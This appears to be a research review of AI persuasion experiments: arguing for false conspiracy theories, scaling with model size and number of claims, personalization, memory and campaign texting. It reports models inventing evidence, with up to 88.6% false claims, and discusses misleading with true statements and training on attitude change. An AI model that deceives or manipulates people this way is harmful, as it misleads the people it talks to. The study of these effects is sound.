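Political questions usually have true facts on both sides, so they can't show what happens when a persuader has to argue for something false. Costello and colleagues tested this by reversing the 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 Turbo talked people out of conspiracy theories. They recruited 3,996 Americans, who each named a theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Fact-checking classed 91% of the theories as false. Software randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory, and people then rated their belief again. The researchers included no neutral group because neutral chats had barely changed people's beliefs in earlier experiments.

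| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when arguing against it (points) | Share of claims for the theory that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
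| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |

Except where the researchers required accuracy, GPT-4o moved people towards the false theory about as far as away from it, so a reward based on attitude change would have been about the same for either. In the GPT-4o experiments, people also said the model made stronger arguments and gave them more new information when it argued for the theory, so asking them to judge the conversation would not have corrected the reward. The one difference in favour of truth was that 16% of people changed by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

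The three newest models in the table were allowed to invent evidence, and the one that lied least changed people's beliefs the most. This further supports the idea that false claims are not especially persuasive. GPT-5.2 was also allowed to invent evidence, but it mostly refused. When instructed to argue for the theory, it argued against it in 62.5% of conversations, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points.

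#### What an instruction to be accurate changed

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims reduced its effect when arguing for the theory from 11.9 points to 4.6, but made no significant difference when it argued against the theory. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the model switching sides. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to argue for the theory, it presented accurate facts and ended up arguing against it, which lowered belief by 14.4 points. But even when it did argue for the theory, it kept only 64% of its former effect, or about 7.6 points. On these figures, switching sides explains around two fifths of the drop, and weaker arguments explain the rest.

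The weaker arguments complicate the by-product account, because the model became less persuasive while making about as many relevant claims as before (12.0 per conversation, compared with 12.6). False claims may therefore matter little when a persuader has plenty of true ones, but matter a good deal when the conclusion is false and there is little good evidence for it.

Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for the theory raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third, where the model had the accuracy instruction. A model can mislead with true statements by leaving out context or by placing facts together to suggest a false link. Penalizing false claims in training would therefore remove only part of the problem, and would push the model toward misleading with true statements.

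#### Scores that favour the truth

On some other measures in the same experiments, arguing for the truth did have a larger effect. In the fourth experiment, people wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. When the models argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude and Grok argued for it, that share rose by less than 9 points, although belief rose by more than 20. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about a number they give a researcher. Nobody published anything, so this measures intention.

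The corrections are more useful to a developer. For ethical reasons, the researchers followed each misleading conversation with a second one, in which another copy of the model rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the fourth, people whom a model had argued out of a theory also received a correction, and they stayed persuaded. Measuring attitude change after an opponent's reply would therefore have penalized the false arguments and still rewarded the true ones. But every rating would need a second conversation, and an operator who wants people to believe something false would have no reason to add one.

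## Do persuasive gains level off?

Training could stop raising a persuader's score for several reasons. A bigger model may persuade hardly better than a smaller one, and one more fact may add little to an argument that already has thirty. A developer who has exhausted the gains from size or facts can look for another way to improve the persuader. But the rating scale ends at 100, which leaves little room to raise the ratings of people who already agree, however good the persuader is.

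### Model size

The clearest evidence of levelling-off comes from short written messages. For *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 25,982 American adults in April and May 2024. Each person read one message of about 200 words, or none, and then rated their agreement with a policy such as abolishing the electoral college. People wrote some of the messages, and 24 language models wrote the rest. Twenty-two of the models were open, with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable weights inside a model). The researchers used the same 10,000 examples to train all 22 to follow instructions, so that differences in post-training would not distort the comparison. The other two were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers assumed had 300 billion parameters each.

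A message from a model of average size, 37.9 billion parameters, raised agreement by 5.8 points. The fitted relationship was roughly

effect = 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(parameters / 37.9 billion),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling a model's size adds 1.26 × ln 2, or 0.87 points, whether it goes from 10 to 20 billion parameters or from 100 to 200 billion, so each further point costs far more than the last. A model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen1.5-7B, was about as persuasive as Claude 3 Opus. None of the 24 models significantly beat the human-written messages.

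The stronger claim, that single messages are close to a ceiling, depends on which curve is fitted to the data. Under the logarithmic formula above, going from 300 billion to 30 trillion parameters would add 1.26 × ln 100, or 5.8 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also tried four other curves. The best fit was a log-logistic curve, which flattens towards a maximum and would add only 1.25 points over the same range. A power law would allow as much as 5 points. When the researchers predicted each model's result from the others, the average errors were similar, at 1.40 for the log-logistic curve, 1.47 for the logarithmic one and 1.51 for the power law. Another measure of fit favoured the log-logistic curve more clearly, especially if the two commercial models really had 1.7 trillion parameters, as unconfirmed reports suggested. So the evidence leans towards the flatter curve, but extrapolating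 from 300 billion to 30 trillion parameters is uncertain.

The gains may also level off because much of the apparent benefit of size comes from small models learning to write a coherent argument at all, and larger models can already do this. The researchers scored each message from 0 to 3 for whether it was readable, stayed on topic and argued for the right side. Models that averaged 2 or less persuaded nobody, and after adjusting for this score, size no longer predicted persuasion. The two commercial models already had the full 3. The researchers warn that the score may be a proxy for something they did not measure. They also put the ceiling for a single message at about 12 points, but say it could be higher for models trained to persuade, which theirs were not.

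#### Size in conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* repeated the comparison with live conversations and 17 models, the largest of which used about 64,000 times as much computation in pre-training (the first pass over text) as the smallest. Each tenfold increase in computation was associated with 1.59 more points of attitude change (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). At that rate, a hundredfold increase would add about 3.2 points to the 10.6 that the study takes as the level of the leading models in 2025, bringing it to about 13.8. Doubling the 10.6 by size alone would take 6.7 tenfold increases, or more than four million times the computation.

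The results for messages and conversations are closer than they look, because one study measured scale in parameters and the other in computation. Developers usually use extra computation partly to train a bigger model and partly to train it on more text. If they split a tenfold increase evenly, the model grows about 3.2 times, and the single-message formula predicts a gain of 1.26 × ln 3.2, or about 1.5 points, almost the same as the figure for conversations. Both sets of data fit a slow, steady rise, and the disagreement is about whether it continues beyond the largest models.

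Among the commercial models, the rise was only 0.32 points per tenfold increase, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. That interval includes the overall figure of 1.59, so by itself this result can't show that size has stopped helping. But the slope was significantly lower than the 1.83 points found among open models that all had the same post-training. This is probably because companies post-train their models in very different ways, which can hide or outweigh the effect of size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o persuaded better than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, though by outside estimates those models used about 5 and 12 times as much pre-training computation, respectively.

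#### Conversation against a single message

Changing the format added about as much as a hundredfold increase in computation would. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, some people read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's message moved them 6.1 points and GPT-4.5's 6.9, and conversations with the same models moved people 2.94 and 3.60 points further. The study gives these gains as 41% and 52%. (2.94 is actually 48% of 6.1, so the 41% presumably uses a slightly different baseline.)

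Part of the gain probably comes from the extra time people spend in a conversation. A 200-word message takes less than a minute to read, while the average conversation lasted nine minutes. An ordinary essay as long as the AI's side of a conversation would be a fairer comparison and might narrow the gap.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a single generic one on controversial issues in the United States. Their studies were smaller and could easily have missed a difference of 3 points. The two results are compatible if conversation helps by a few points, but hard to reconcile if it helps a great deal.

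Persuasive gains can therefore continue even after single messages stop becoming more persuasive. A developer who looked only at single messages in 2024 could reasonably have concluded that little room for improvement was left, but within a year that estimate would have been several points too low.

### The amount of information

In the 2026 contest with debaters and canvassers, attitude change rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, by about 3.7 points for each unit. Multiplying the number of claims by a given factor therefore always adds the same number of points:

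change in effect = 3.7 × ln(new number of claims / old number of claims).

Doubling the number of claims adds 3.7 × ln 2, or about 2.6 points. The table starts from the AI's measured effect of 13.9 points with 37 claims.

| Claims per conversation | Predicted effect (points) | Gain from one more claim (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9.7 | 0.30 |
| 37 | 13.9 | 0.10 |
| 74 | 16.5 | 0.05 |
| 148 | 19.0 | 0.02 |

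The last two rows go beyond what the researchers tested and rest on the unproven assumption that the claims themselves persuade people. Even if they do, reading time would limit the gains before the formula did. At the AI's roughly 48 words per claim, 74 claims would take about 14 minutes to read, which is the whole length of the median conversation. The AI therefore has room to double its number of claims about once more, and less room if the persuadee is to reply.

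*How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the 2025 study, suggests that a persuader may also run out of accurate facts. If so, the gains of a persuader that must stay accurate would level off earlier than those of one that need not, at least on questions where good evidence is limited.

Whether this leaves room for training depends on why the number of claims matters. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that, besides informing or impressing people, more claims may raise the chance of including the argument a particular person is most open to. Suppose one argument in twenty would move a given person and the persuader chooses blindly. Then 12 claims would include at least one such argument 46% of the time, 37 claims 85% and 74 claims 98%, so the gains flatten. A persuader that doubled its hit rate to one in ten would include one 72% of the time with only 12 claims.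 In that case, training on attitude change could still help a lot after adding facts had stopped helping, because it would teach the model which arguments tend to work. Choosing claims better would help much less if a longer list merely looks stronger.

### The end of the scale

AI's lead in the 2026 contest was 8.7 points among initial opponents but 3.7 among people who were already favourable. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the bounded scale may be part of the reason.

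A rough calculation suggests that lack of room for ratings to rise could explain most of the drop. It assumes that first ratings average 50 with a standard deviation of 25, about the spread in the 1,500-person chatbot experiment mentioned earlier. A person at the 25th percentile then starts at about 33, and a person at the 75th at about 67. If a persuader's advantage is proportional to the distance left to 100, a lead of 8.7 points with the first person shrinks to 4.3 with the second, not far above the measured 3.7.

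The average person, though, is still far from the end of the scale. Moving everyone from 50 to 100 would be an effect of 50 points, so 13.9 is a little over a quarter of what the scale allows. In the same experiments, just over half of the people who at first opposed the persuader's position still did not support it after talking to AI. The other 48% did, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

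### The best combination so far

The largest average effect in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* is 15.9 points, for the mix of model, instruction, personalization and training predicted to be most persuasive. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, that mix had an estimated effect of 26.5 points, compared with 15.2 for the average mix. Someone who started at 25 and moved 26.5 points would finish at about 51, roughly neutral.

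The 15.9 figure is the best result available from the tools the researchers had in May 2025, which were a few commercial models, some open ones, eight instructions and a reward model that chose between replies. They had not pushed any tool that worked to its limit, so the figure does not show the most that AI can do.

Adding up the gains from known methods gives a crude forecast. AI averaged 13.9 points in 2026. A hundredfold increase in computation would add 3.2 points, doubling the number of claims 2.6, and selection by a reward model perhaps 0.8. The total is about 20.5, only about half more than the 2026 average. Even this is generous, because larger models may persuade better partly by making more claims, in which case the sum counts some gains twice. The forecast leaves out reinforcement learning on live ratings, for which nobody has published a result.

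### Arguments for more room

These curves describe short text conversations about policy. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, considers a much broader kind of persuasion, which includes changing what people think others believe. Linch argues that AI can significantly exceed the best humans at this, and is reasonably likely to do so in the near future. To meet Linch's standard, an AI would have to be meaningfully better, on several important dimensions, than people like Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy. It would not need "cognitive exploits", inputs that hijack a person's thinking as malicious code hijacks a program.

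That definition makes the claim easier to believe. If superhuman persuasion meant a paragraph that nobody could resist, the flat curves above would be strong evidence against it. Clinton succeeded by spending years choosing whom to talk to, remembering what they cared about and deciding what to promise them. An AI could get better at all of this without scoring higher in a 14-minute chat. But for the same reason, the chat experiments give Linch little support. Training on attitude change in one conversation would not obviously help, since a reward given at the end of a chat doesn't account for trust that becomes useful two years later. Linch also now thinks it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will arrive before AI can fully automate AI research.

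Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade someone to do something is to find an action that is in their interest and show them true evidence that it is. An AI that was extremely good at finding actions that benefit both the persuadee and itself would be extremely persuasive without any manipulation. Binder therefore treats honest persuasion as a lower bound on how persuasive AI could be, and thinks this bound is likely to be well above human ability.

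Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who became Democratic leader in the US Senate when the post carried little formal power and its two previous holders had lost their seats because of it. Senators held committee places largely by seniority, and many wanted different ones. Johnson treated all 203 places as open to trade, arranged exchanges that left senators better off, and gained influence in return. Many senators disliked and distrusted him but still dealt with him. Binder compares this to a market maker in finance, who buys from people who want to sell now, sells later to people who want to buy, and keeps a cut.

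There are 20,503 possible two-way swaps among 203 places, which is too many for one politician to remember but still manageable. Among a million people with one thing each to trade, there are about 500 billion. An AI could search far more of these swaps than a person could, and each good deal would encourage people to tell it more about what they want.

This seems to be the best argument that persuasion has room above the human level, because it doesn't depend on people being more gullible than evolution left them. But it is a weak reply to the levelling-off data, because it concerns a different kind of persuasion. Johnson persuaded senators by changing what was on offer, while the AI in the experiments could offer only arguments, and no deal it could arrange would make someone want to abolish the monarchy. Binder's mechanism would affect whether people accept proposals, so a developer would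 have to train on acceptance and let the persuader make real offers. The argument also gives no reason to expect AI to be superhuman at persuading people of things that are false or bad for them.

Competition could also limit AI persuasion. Rival AIs would have to offer better terms, and people might use their own AI to compare offers. Binder doubts that this would stay balanced, since an AI that finds slightly better deals could use the proceeds to find still more.

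### Hard psychological limits

The main argument that gains do level off is that the limit lies in the people being persuaded. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* cites influential theories of communication that posit hard psychological limits to persuasion, and says these may restrict further gains. People hold their attitudes for reasons that a conversation does not address, such as loyalty to a group, and their attention is limited. If these limits hold, a better persuader would approach the same maximum effect as a worse one, but sooner.

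The survey *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) suggests that language models may have little to add to the best human messages, because advertisers, campaigners and governments have long worked to refine persuasion. The single-message results fit this view, since no model significantly beat the human-written texts, but AI has since beaten prepared experts in live conversation. The survey also raises the possibility that AI messages on both sides of an argument would cancel out. That could well happen in an election, but each AI persuader could still be superhuman when unopposed.

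The human persuaders in the 2026 contest had similar results within each group, but not because persuadees had reached a limit on how far they would go. People from the same pool moved several points further when they talked to an AI at full speed. If a hard limit exists for a conversation of this kind, it is above 13.9 points.

A limit on attitude change per word is more plausible, since AI and human persuaders tied when the AI was held to human length and pace. But nobody has trained an AI to persuade under those constraints, so the tie could reflect either a real limit or a lack of training.

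As in the petition experiments, getting people to listen may be the more immediate limit. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the amount of content people see varies far more than how persuasive each piece is, so exposure can matter more than skill for changing a whole population's attitudes. The hundredfold increase in computation worked out above would raise the effect of a conversation by about 30%. A campaign would get the same total change in attitudes by getting about 30% more people to talk to its existing model.

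## How much does tailoring the message to the person add?

Another way to change people's attitudes more is to fit the arguments to each person, which researchers call personalization or, in politics, microtargeting. AI could do this better than any human. Professional canvassers talk to thousands of people and can't remember much about most of them. An AI could store every conversation and, before writing to someone, check what they believe, why, and what has moved them before. If its developer also trained it on how much each person's attitude rating changed, it might learn which arguments work on whom.

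Tailoring helps only if people differ in which message works best on them, not just in how easy they are to persuade. Suppose an argument about cost moves Anna by 10 points and Ben by 2, while an argument about fairness moves Anna by 8 and Ben by 1. Cost is the better argument for both, so tailoring adds nothing. If fairness moved Ben by 5 instead, matching the argument to the person would move them by 7.5 points on average, compared with 6 for using cost on both and 6.5 for using fairness on both.

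*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) cites research suggesting that a persuasive political message usually moves most kinds of people by similar amounts. It also cites a 2023 study by Tappin and colleagues in which targeting helped, but only on some issues.

### Three methods in live conversation

The largest test is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which tried three methods:

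1. Facts in the prompt: the model received the person's starting rating and their own written explanation of it.
2. Fine-tuning on personal data: in about half of the training conversations, the model also saw the person's rating, explanation and nine further facts. These were age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in their view and how much the issue mattered to them.
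3. A personalized reward model: the researchers trained the reward model on a similar mixture, then let chance decide whether it saw the personal data when choosing replies.

Personalization added 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalization method added more than 1 point in any study. The 0.43-point gain is about a twentieth of the average conversation's effect and a fifth of the gain from telling the model to lead with information. Because ratings had a standard deviation of 16 points, a study would need about 21,700 people per group to detect that gain. Smaller studies that find no benefit from tailoring are therefore consistent with this result.

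The figure measures only the benefit of having personal data in advance, not the full benefit of adapting to the person. An AI without that data still read everything the person typed and could answer their objections as they came up. Many people probably repeated in the chat much of what they had written beforehand. Part of the 3-point advantage of conversations over single messages may come from adapting in this way, which the personalization test couldn't isolate. The newest models tested date from early 2025, and later ones may use personal data better.

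### Demographic facts in a single message

Hackenburg and Margetts had tested a simpler version in 2023 with GPT-4 and 8,587 Americans. Each person outside the control group read one message of about 200 words. For most of them, software added one to nine facts about the person to GPT-4's instructions, from a list of ten that included age, religion, occupation and party. Some people got a generic message instead, and others got one tailored to incorrect details about them.

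| Issue | Generic message (points) | Tailored to the person's real facts (points) | Tailored to wrong facts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

The overall gap between generic and correctly tailored messages could be chance, but on China and NATO the tailored messages did significantly worse. Each extra fact given to GPT-4 added 0.13 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and no single fact was more useful than the others.

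Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The best case for a policy may depend little on who hears it. GPT-4 may not know what people in a given group actually think. Or its post-training may have reduced each group to its most common opinion, so it writes to a stereotype. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agree with their critics that the result doesn't show that AI personalization can't work, and they expect other experiments to find benefits.

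Argyle and colleagues compared generic and tailored messages from GPT-4 on immigration and on politics in schools, with more than 1,800 people in each study. They found no clear difference in persuasion, though they could have missed one of less than about 1.5 points. They also had a model summarize the main argument of each message in one sentence. The tailored and generic messages were worded differently, but their summaries overlapped strongly. GPT-4 had apparently used the personal facts to change how the message sounded and left the argument much the same, which may help explain why tailoring made no clear difference.

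Results from 2026 are also mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for donations in two studies. Tailored appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of them, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worst. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), American parents read a letter about climate change, and a letter from their own future child did no meaningfully better than one from a generic future person. The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues can't resolve this question, because only one of its 12 comparisons involved a personalized AI.

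### Matching messages to personality

Researchers who tailor messages to personality report better results, but they usually measure something other than attitude change. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues had ChatGPT write adverts and political appeals for particular types of people, such as an iPhone advert for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic". Across studies with 1,788 participants, 30 of 33 effects favoured messages that matched the reader, and 20 of those were statistically significant.

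Most of these comparisons are between a message that matches the person and one written for a different type of person. An introvert may prefer the quiet iPhone advert because the loud one is annoying, which doesn't show that the quiet one beats a good generic advert. The wrongly tailored messages in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment suggest that a mismatch can make a message less persuasive. Only the last of the studies by Matz and colleagues included generic adverts. People who first saw a personalized advert for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who first saw a generic one, on a scale that ran up to $2,000. For Nike trainers, the difference could be due to chance.

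The studies measured ratings of the message and hypothetical spending, so they don't show whether anyone changed their mind. In a preregistered study where each person saw only one version of each message, matching raised the ratings but had no significant effect on what people would pay or donate. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that people also rate political adverts as more persuasive when the adverts match their personality. Warning pop-ups did not eliminate this advantage in three later studies reported in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025). Impressions and decisions also differed in the charity chatbot experiments that *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews, where changing a chatbot's emotional tone or apparent personality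 changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change their donations.

Matz and colleagues also gave ChatGPT a full personality profile instead of one trait. It wrote a separate sentence for each trait in turn. A good human persuader would presumably combine the traits into one appeal, and newer models might too.

### Why the GPT-4 debates pointed the other way

People who favour tailoring often cite the experiment in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4 with personal facts about its opponents beat human debaters. The published version reports an 81.2% increase in odds compared with the human debaters, slightly below the 81.7% in the 2024 version. Dalmiere and colleagues misread this as the gain over a persuader without personal data. Partly because of that misreading, they tailored all of their AI-written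 texts, so their study can't show what tailoring adds.

GPT-4 with personal data had 81.2% higher odds than human debaters without it. GPT-4 without the data already had 21.9% higher odds than those humans, so the data raised its odds by about 49% (1.812 / 1.219 = 1.49). Dividing the logarithm of 1.49 by 1.81, a standard conversion, gives 0.22 standard deviations, or 4.4 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 20. This is ten times the gain in the 2025 conversations.

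| | Debates (Salvi and colleagues) | Single messages (Hackenburg and Margetts) | Conversations (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 300 debates with GPT-4 | 8,587 people | About 91,000 conversations |
| Persuadee's task | Defend an assigned side in three timed stages | Read about 200 words | Discuss the issue for two to ten turns |
| Personal data | Six demographic and political facts | One to nine facts | Rating and reasons, in some tests with nine facts |
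| Outcome | One rating from 1 to 5 | Five questions, asked only afterwards | Average of three ratings from 0 to 100 |
| Gain from tailoring (points) | About 4.4, converted from odds | −1.4 | 0.43 |

Sampling error could explain most of the disagreement. Salvi and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04 for the difference between the two versions of GPT-4, which implies a confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 8.5 points. That range includes the 0.43-point gain from the later conversations. With about 150 debates per version, a difference has to reach 4 or 5 points to be statistically significant. If the true gain were 0.43 points, any significant result from a study of this size would overstate it about tenfold.

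The format may also have contributed. Software assigned persuadees a side to defend in the debate, whatever they believed. In every version except GPT-4 with personal facts, they tended to end up closer to that side. The facts may have helped GPT-4 stop people from talking themselves into the position they were assigned, which hardly happens when someone just reads a message.

Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in writing style between the two versions of GPT-4, and suspect that the facts about the person changed which points it raised. Choosing the right points would matter a lot in their debates, where GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences per stage. It should also have helped in the later conversations, which contained only 5.6 checkable claims on average, but tailoring added less than a point there.

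### Stated reasons and long acquaintance

People of the same age, sex and party may oppose a policy for opposite reasons, and a persuader that knows their reasons can answer them directly. The first of the three methods in the 2025 conversations gave the AI those reasons and added less than a point. GPT-4 Turbo also answered people's own reasons when it talked them out of conspiracy theories in 2024, but that experiment had no version of the AI without this information, so its contribution is unknown.

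A friend or a good salesman knows how this person has reacted before, which is more useful. No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI that remembers many conversations with someone persuades them better than one that starts afresh each time. Argyle and colleagues list the effects of repeated contact and personal bonds among the questions their experiments leave open.

The closest attempt is *MERIT* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), which describes an agent that sells motor insurance to the same customers year after year. The 60 customers were fictional, and a language model wrote most of their replies. The agent keeps notes on past conversations, how receptive each customer is, which strategies worked and what the customer bargained for. At each turn, a referee model also compares three candidate replies and stores the best one with the reason for choosing it. With two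 different underlying models, the agent scored 4.10 and 4.74 out of 5 for persuasive appeal, higher than other memory systems.

Studies that follow real people do not measure how much tailoring adds to persuasion. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026), 24 students talked to an AI in ten daily sessions and rated how familiar it felt and how willing they were to confide in it. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italian adults discuss one topic, such as climate change, with the same randomly assigned model once a week for four weeks. They did not compare versions with and without memory of earlier weeks.

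### Learning what works on one person

Memory would help only if the persuader could learn from it, and one person's ratings are a poor teacher. Suppose a persuader has two strategies, facts and personal stories, that work equally well on average. Half of people move 4 points further with facts and half move 4 points further with stories. This is generous, since 4 points is about the gap between the best and worst of the eight strategies in the 2025 study. Suppose also that a person's attitude change varies by 10 points from one conversation to the next for unrelated reasons. The persuader tries each strategy n times, then keeps the one with the higher average. The chance that it keeps the right one is

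Φ(4 × √(n/2) / 10),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above the mean.

| Conversations with the same person | Chance of picking the better strategy | Average gain over using one strategy on everyone (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 74% | 0.9 |
| 40 | 90% | 1.6 |

Perfect knowledge of the person would add 2 points. If people differed by only 2 points instead of 4, ten conversations would add about a quarter of a point. Each conversation would also have to cover a new issue.

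A reward model can learn faster by pooling similar people, but this also takes a lot of data. With a standard deviation of 20 points, testing whether one strategy beats another by 2 points takes about 3,100 people. Testing whether its lead is 2 points larger among older people than among younger ones takes four times as many, about 12,500, because the test compares two differences, each measured on half of the sample. If the lead is only 1 point larger, the test takes about 50,000 people. That is nearly the number of conversations that went into the 2025 reward model, and the test would cover only one trait and one pair of strategies.

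Training doesn't need that much certainty. But the small gain from the personalized reward model could mean either that people respond to arguments in much the same way, or that the model had too few training conversations to learn how they differ. More data could distinguish between them. A company with its own chatbot could collect 40 conversations from a daily user in six weeks, but it would have to keep people talking and answering questions about their views. In Carrillo and colleagues' study, 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four weekly conversations.

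## How far do people resist persuasion, and how long do its effects last?

People who sign up to talk with an AI often drop out, and a campaign has a harder job because the people it wants to persuade never signed up. They may ignore the message, push back during the conversation, or return to their old view within weeks. Ratings taken right after a paid conversation capture only the pushback, so training on them neither teaches a model to get people's attention nor rewards it for lasting effects.

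### Getting a reply

Tadepalli argues that AI can out-debate people but can't make them listen. Participants in persuasion experiments are paid to listen, whereas a canvasser has to keep people from closing the door. Tadepalli also suspects that people willing to sign up for these experiments don't hold their views very strongly.

The most direct evidence comes from campaigns that used chatbots to text voters before the 2026 midterm elections. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that campaigns load with approved material and that can hold thousands of conversations a day. Citing that report, Tadepalli writes that 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

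Other campaigns' figures are similar. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that a group supporting the liberal judge Chris Taylor had a virtual assistant text 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000, or 0.9%, replied. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, Marty Santalucia, whose firm sells AI texting, gave a higher response rate of 5% to 10%, and said that 10% to 20% of those who respond continue for ten texts or more. But he also said that the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one per hundred texts. Both claims can be true if each voter received several texts.

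Suppose a campaign texts a million people and 1.7% reply. If each of those 17,000 people moved by 13.9 points, the average shift AI produced in the 2026 contest with debaters and canvassers, the average attitude among the million would move by 0.24 points (0.017 × 13.9). If attitudes have a standard deviation of 20 points, an experiment would need about 110,000 people in each group to detect that shift, compared with 33 to detect a shift of 13.9 points.

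A developer who included attention in a persuasion score, by scoring everyone the persuader texted and counting silence as zero, would therefore need roughly 3,500 times as many people as one who scored only the conversations. It would be much cheaper to train the opening message separately on whether people reply, because software can count replies for free. Campaigns have hardly tried this, even though getting replies limits them most. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that a human writes and sends the first text in almost all cases, and the AI takes over when someone responds.

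Training on replies would probably help the first campaign that did it more than the tenth. A voter in Cleveland told NPR that she gets up to five political texts a day, many of them clickbait, and can't tell who sent them. Jessica Alter, who helps Democrats with digital marketing, said in the same report that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* describes a small remaining effect on turnout.

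Participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* could stop after two turns and still be paid, but their conversations averaged seven turns. Getting people to start a conversation therefore seems harder than keeping them in it, at least among people who have agreed to take a survey.

#### Influence operations

Tadepalli's other field evidence concerns covert propaganda. OpenAI's first report on it, from 2024, covered five operations that had used the company's models. None scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. Some operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

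That is good evidence that fluent text alone doesn't attract an audience, but weaker evidence about persuasion in 2026, because the models are old and the operations mostly posted messages instead of holding conversations. OpenAI can also report only the operations it catches, and successful ones may be harder to notice. Hackenburg and colleagues cite more recent reports that covert operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations, though they don't claim these work.

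### Why election results can't isolate AI's effect

Tadepalli also looks for AI persuasion in the midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, and Republicans spent about 90% of that. If the ads had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the ads. Suppose the ads gained them one point while pollsters, for unrelated reasons, overestimated them by five. Democrats would then have beaten their polls by four points, as they did. They would also have done so if the ads had no effect and pollsters had overestimated Republicans by four. Polls also pick up any persuasion that happens before the interview, so comparing them with the election result can reveal only persuasion that happens afterwards.

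Also, most of the money went to ads made with AI, while the experiments measured persuasion in conversation. An ad is a fixed message that viewers can't argue with. The chatbots that held conversations reached so few people that even a strong effect on each would be too small to detect given a polling error of four points.

Taylor's win in Wisconsin doesn't show that AI texts persuade voters, either. An AI texted 1.1 million voters on her behalf, but she won by a wide margin and would very likely have won without it. To measure the texts' effect, a campaign would have to choose at random which voters got them and then compare the two groups.

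Tadepalli's evidence shows only that AI has produced no effect large enough to notice without a control group, which is what we would expect from a reply rate of 1% or 2%. It does not establish his broader conclusion that lab persuasion does not translate into the real world.

### Prior commitment

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the easy part, getting attention the difficult part, and changing a view that someone already holds harder still.

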